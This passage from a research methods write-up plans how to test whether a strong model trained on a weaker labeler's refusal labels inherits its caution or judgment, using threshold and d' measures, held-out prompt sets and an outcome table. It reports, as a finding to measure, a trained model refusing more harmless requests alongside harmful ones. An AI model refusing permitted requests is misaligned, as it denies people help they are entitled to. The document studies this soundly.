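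*A Calibrated Instrument* also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent check here would compare two groups of students that learned from the same labeler with different seeds. If the analysis regularly finds a shift between these groups, its intervals are too narrow.

Resampling prompts doesn't capture differences between training runs, so the experimenters should calculate a slope for each seed and report them all. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for their average is about ±0.25 with three seeds and ±0.12 with five. Even with several student seeds, all the labels still come from one small model, so it would be valuable to add a second, separately trained small model.

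A later version of the experiment could have the students write full responses, but random variation in the responses would add noise. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging. In one of his examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behavior under study.

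### Separate data and new kinds of harm

The experimenters need four sets of prompts: one to train the small model, one for the students, one to choose cutoffs and one for the final test.

Dong and colleagues, who steered models toward using tools, checked whether choosing the steering strength on the test itself had inflated their results. They chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the shift on the other half. For four of the five models, the shift in c was within 0.02 of the original. For the fifth, phi-4, the original shift was only 0.03, and it was no longer reliable on the held-out half. Choosing a setting on the test may therefore matter little for large effects, but it could account for a gain as small as the mixed student's.

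Looking at the test repeatedly while developing a method causes a similar problem. Burns and colleagues checked results against gold labels many times, so they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks until late in the project.

The final test should also include kinds of harm that the training prompts leave out, such as fraud and weapons. It should include harmless requests on the same subjects too, because a model that refuses more requests of both kinds could otherwise seem to have better judgment. When *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion, the model refused more harmful requests in other areas, but it also refused more harmless ones.

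Threshold and discrimination may carry over differently to new areas. In the tool-use experiments of Dong and colleagues, the shift in threshold carried over to outside tests, but the better discrimination from training on correct answers did not. There, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts. A student trained on weak labels could likewise keep its labeler's caution in a new area but lose the better judgment it had shown on familiar requests.

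### What the possible results would mean

In the table, "equal" means the interval for the difference in d' lies within ±0.2, and "higher" means it lies above 0. An interval between 0 and 0.2 meets both conditions and indicates a small improvement.

| Slope of c | Student's d' compared with labeler's | Other evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1, average near 0 | Equal | More of the labeler's mistakes than with random-mistake training | Copied the trade-off and many of the mistakes |
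| About 1, average near 0 | Equal | No more of the labeler's mistakes than with random-mistake training | Copied the balance but not the particular mistakes |
| About 1, average well below 0 | Equal | Ceiling model leans toward refusal too | Followed the labeler, with a further shift from the strong model or the training method |
| About 0 | Equal | Thresholds close to the strong model's before training | Kept the strong model's own threshold |
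| About 1 | Higher | d' also higher than before training, and less harmful compliance at the same over-refusal rate | Improved, but inherited the labeler's lean |
| About 0 | Higher | Same as in the previous row | Improved without inheriting the labeler's lean |
| Any | Lower | Ceiling model clearly better than the labeler | Learned worse judgment from the weak labels |
| Any | Higher | d' just as high before training | Ambiguous: better than the labeler, but perhaps not because of the labels |
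| Any | Higher | Same area under the curve as the labeler | Ambiguous: a shift along a curve with unequal spread could look the same |
| Any | Higher at some thresholds and lower at others | Curves cross | No overall answer: the better model depends on the chosen error limit |
| Any | Equal | Ceiling model no better than the labeler | Ambiguous: there may have been no room to improve |
| Any | Interval includes 0 and extends beyond ±0.2 | None | Ambiguous: the test was too small |
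| Varies widely between seeds | Any | None | Ambiguous: partial copying or unstable training |
| About 1 | Higher on familiar harms only | New harms included matching harmless requests | Improved on the trained subjects, with no sign of better judgment beyond them |
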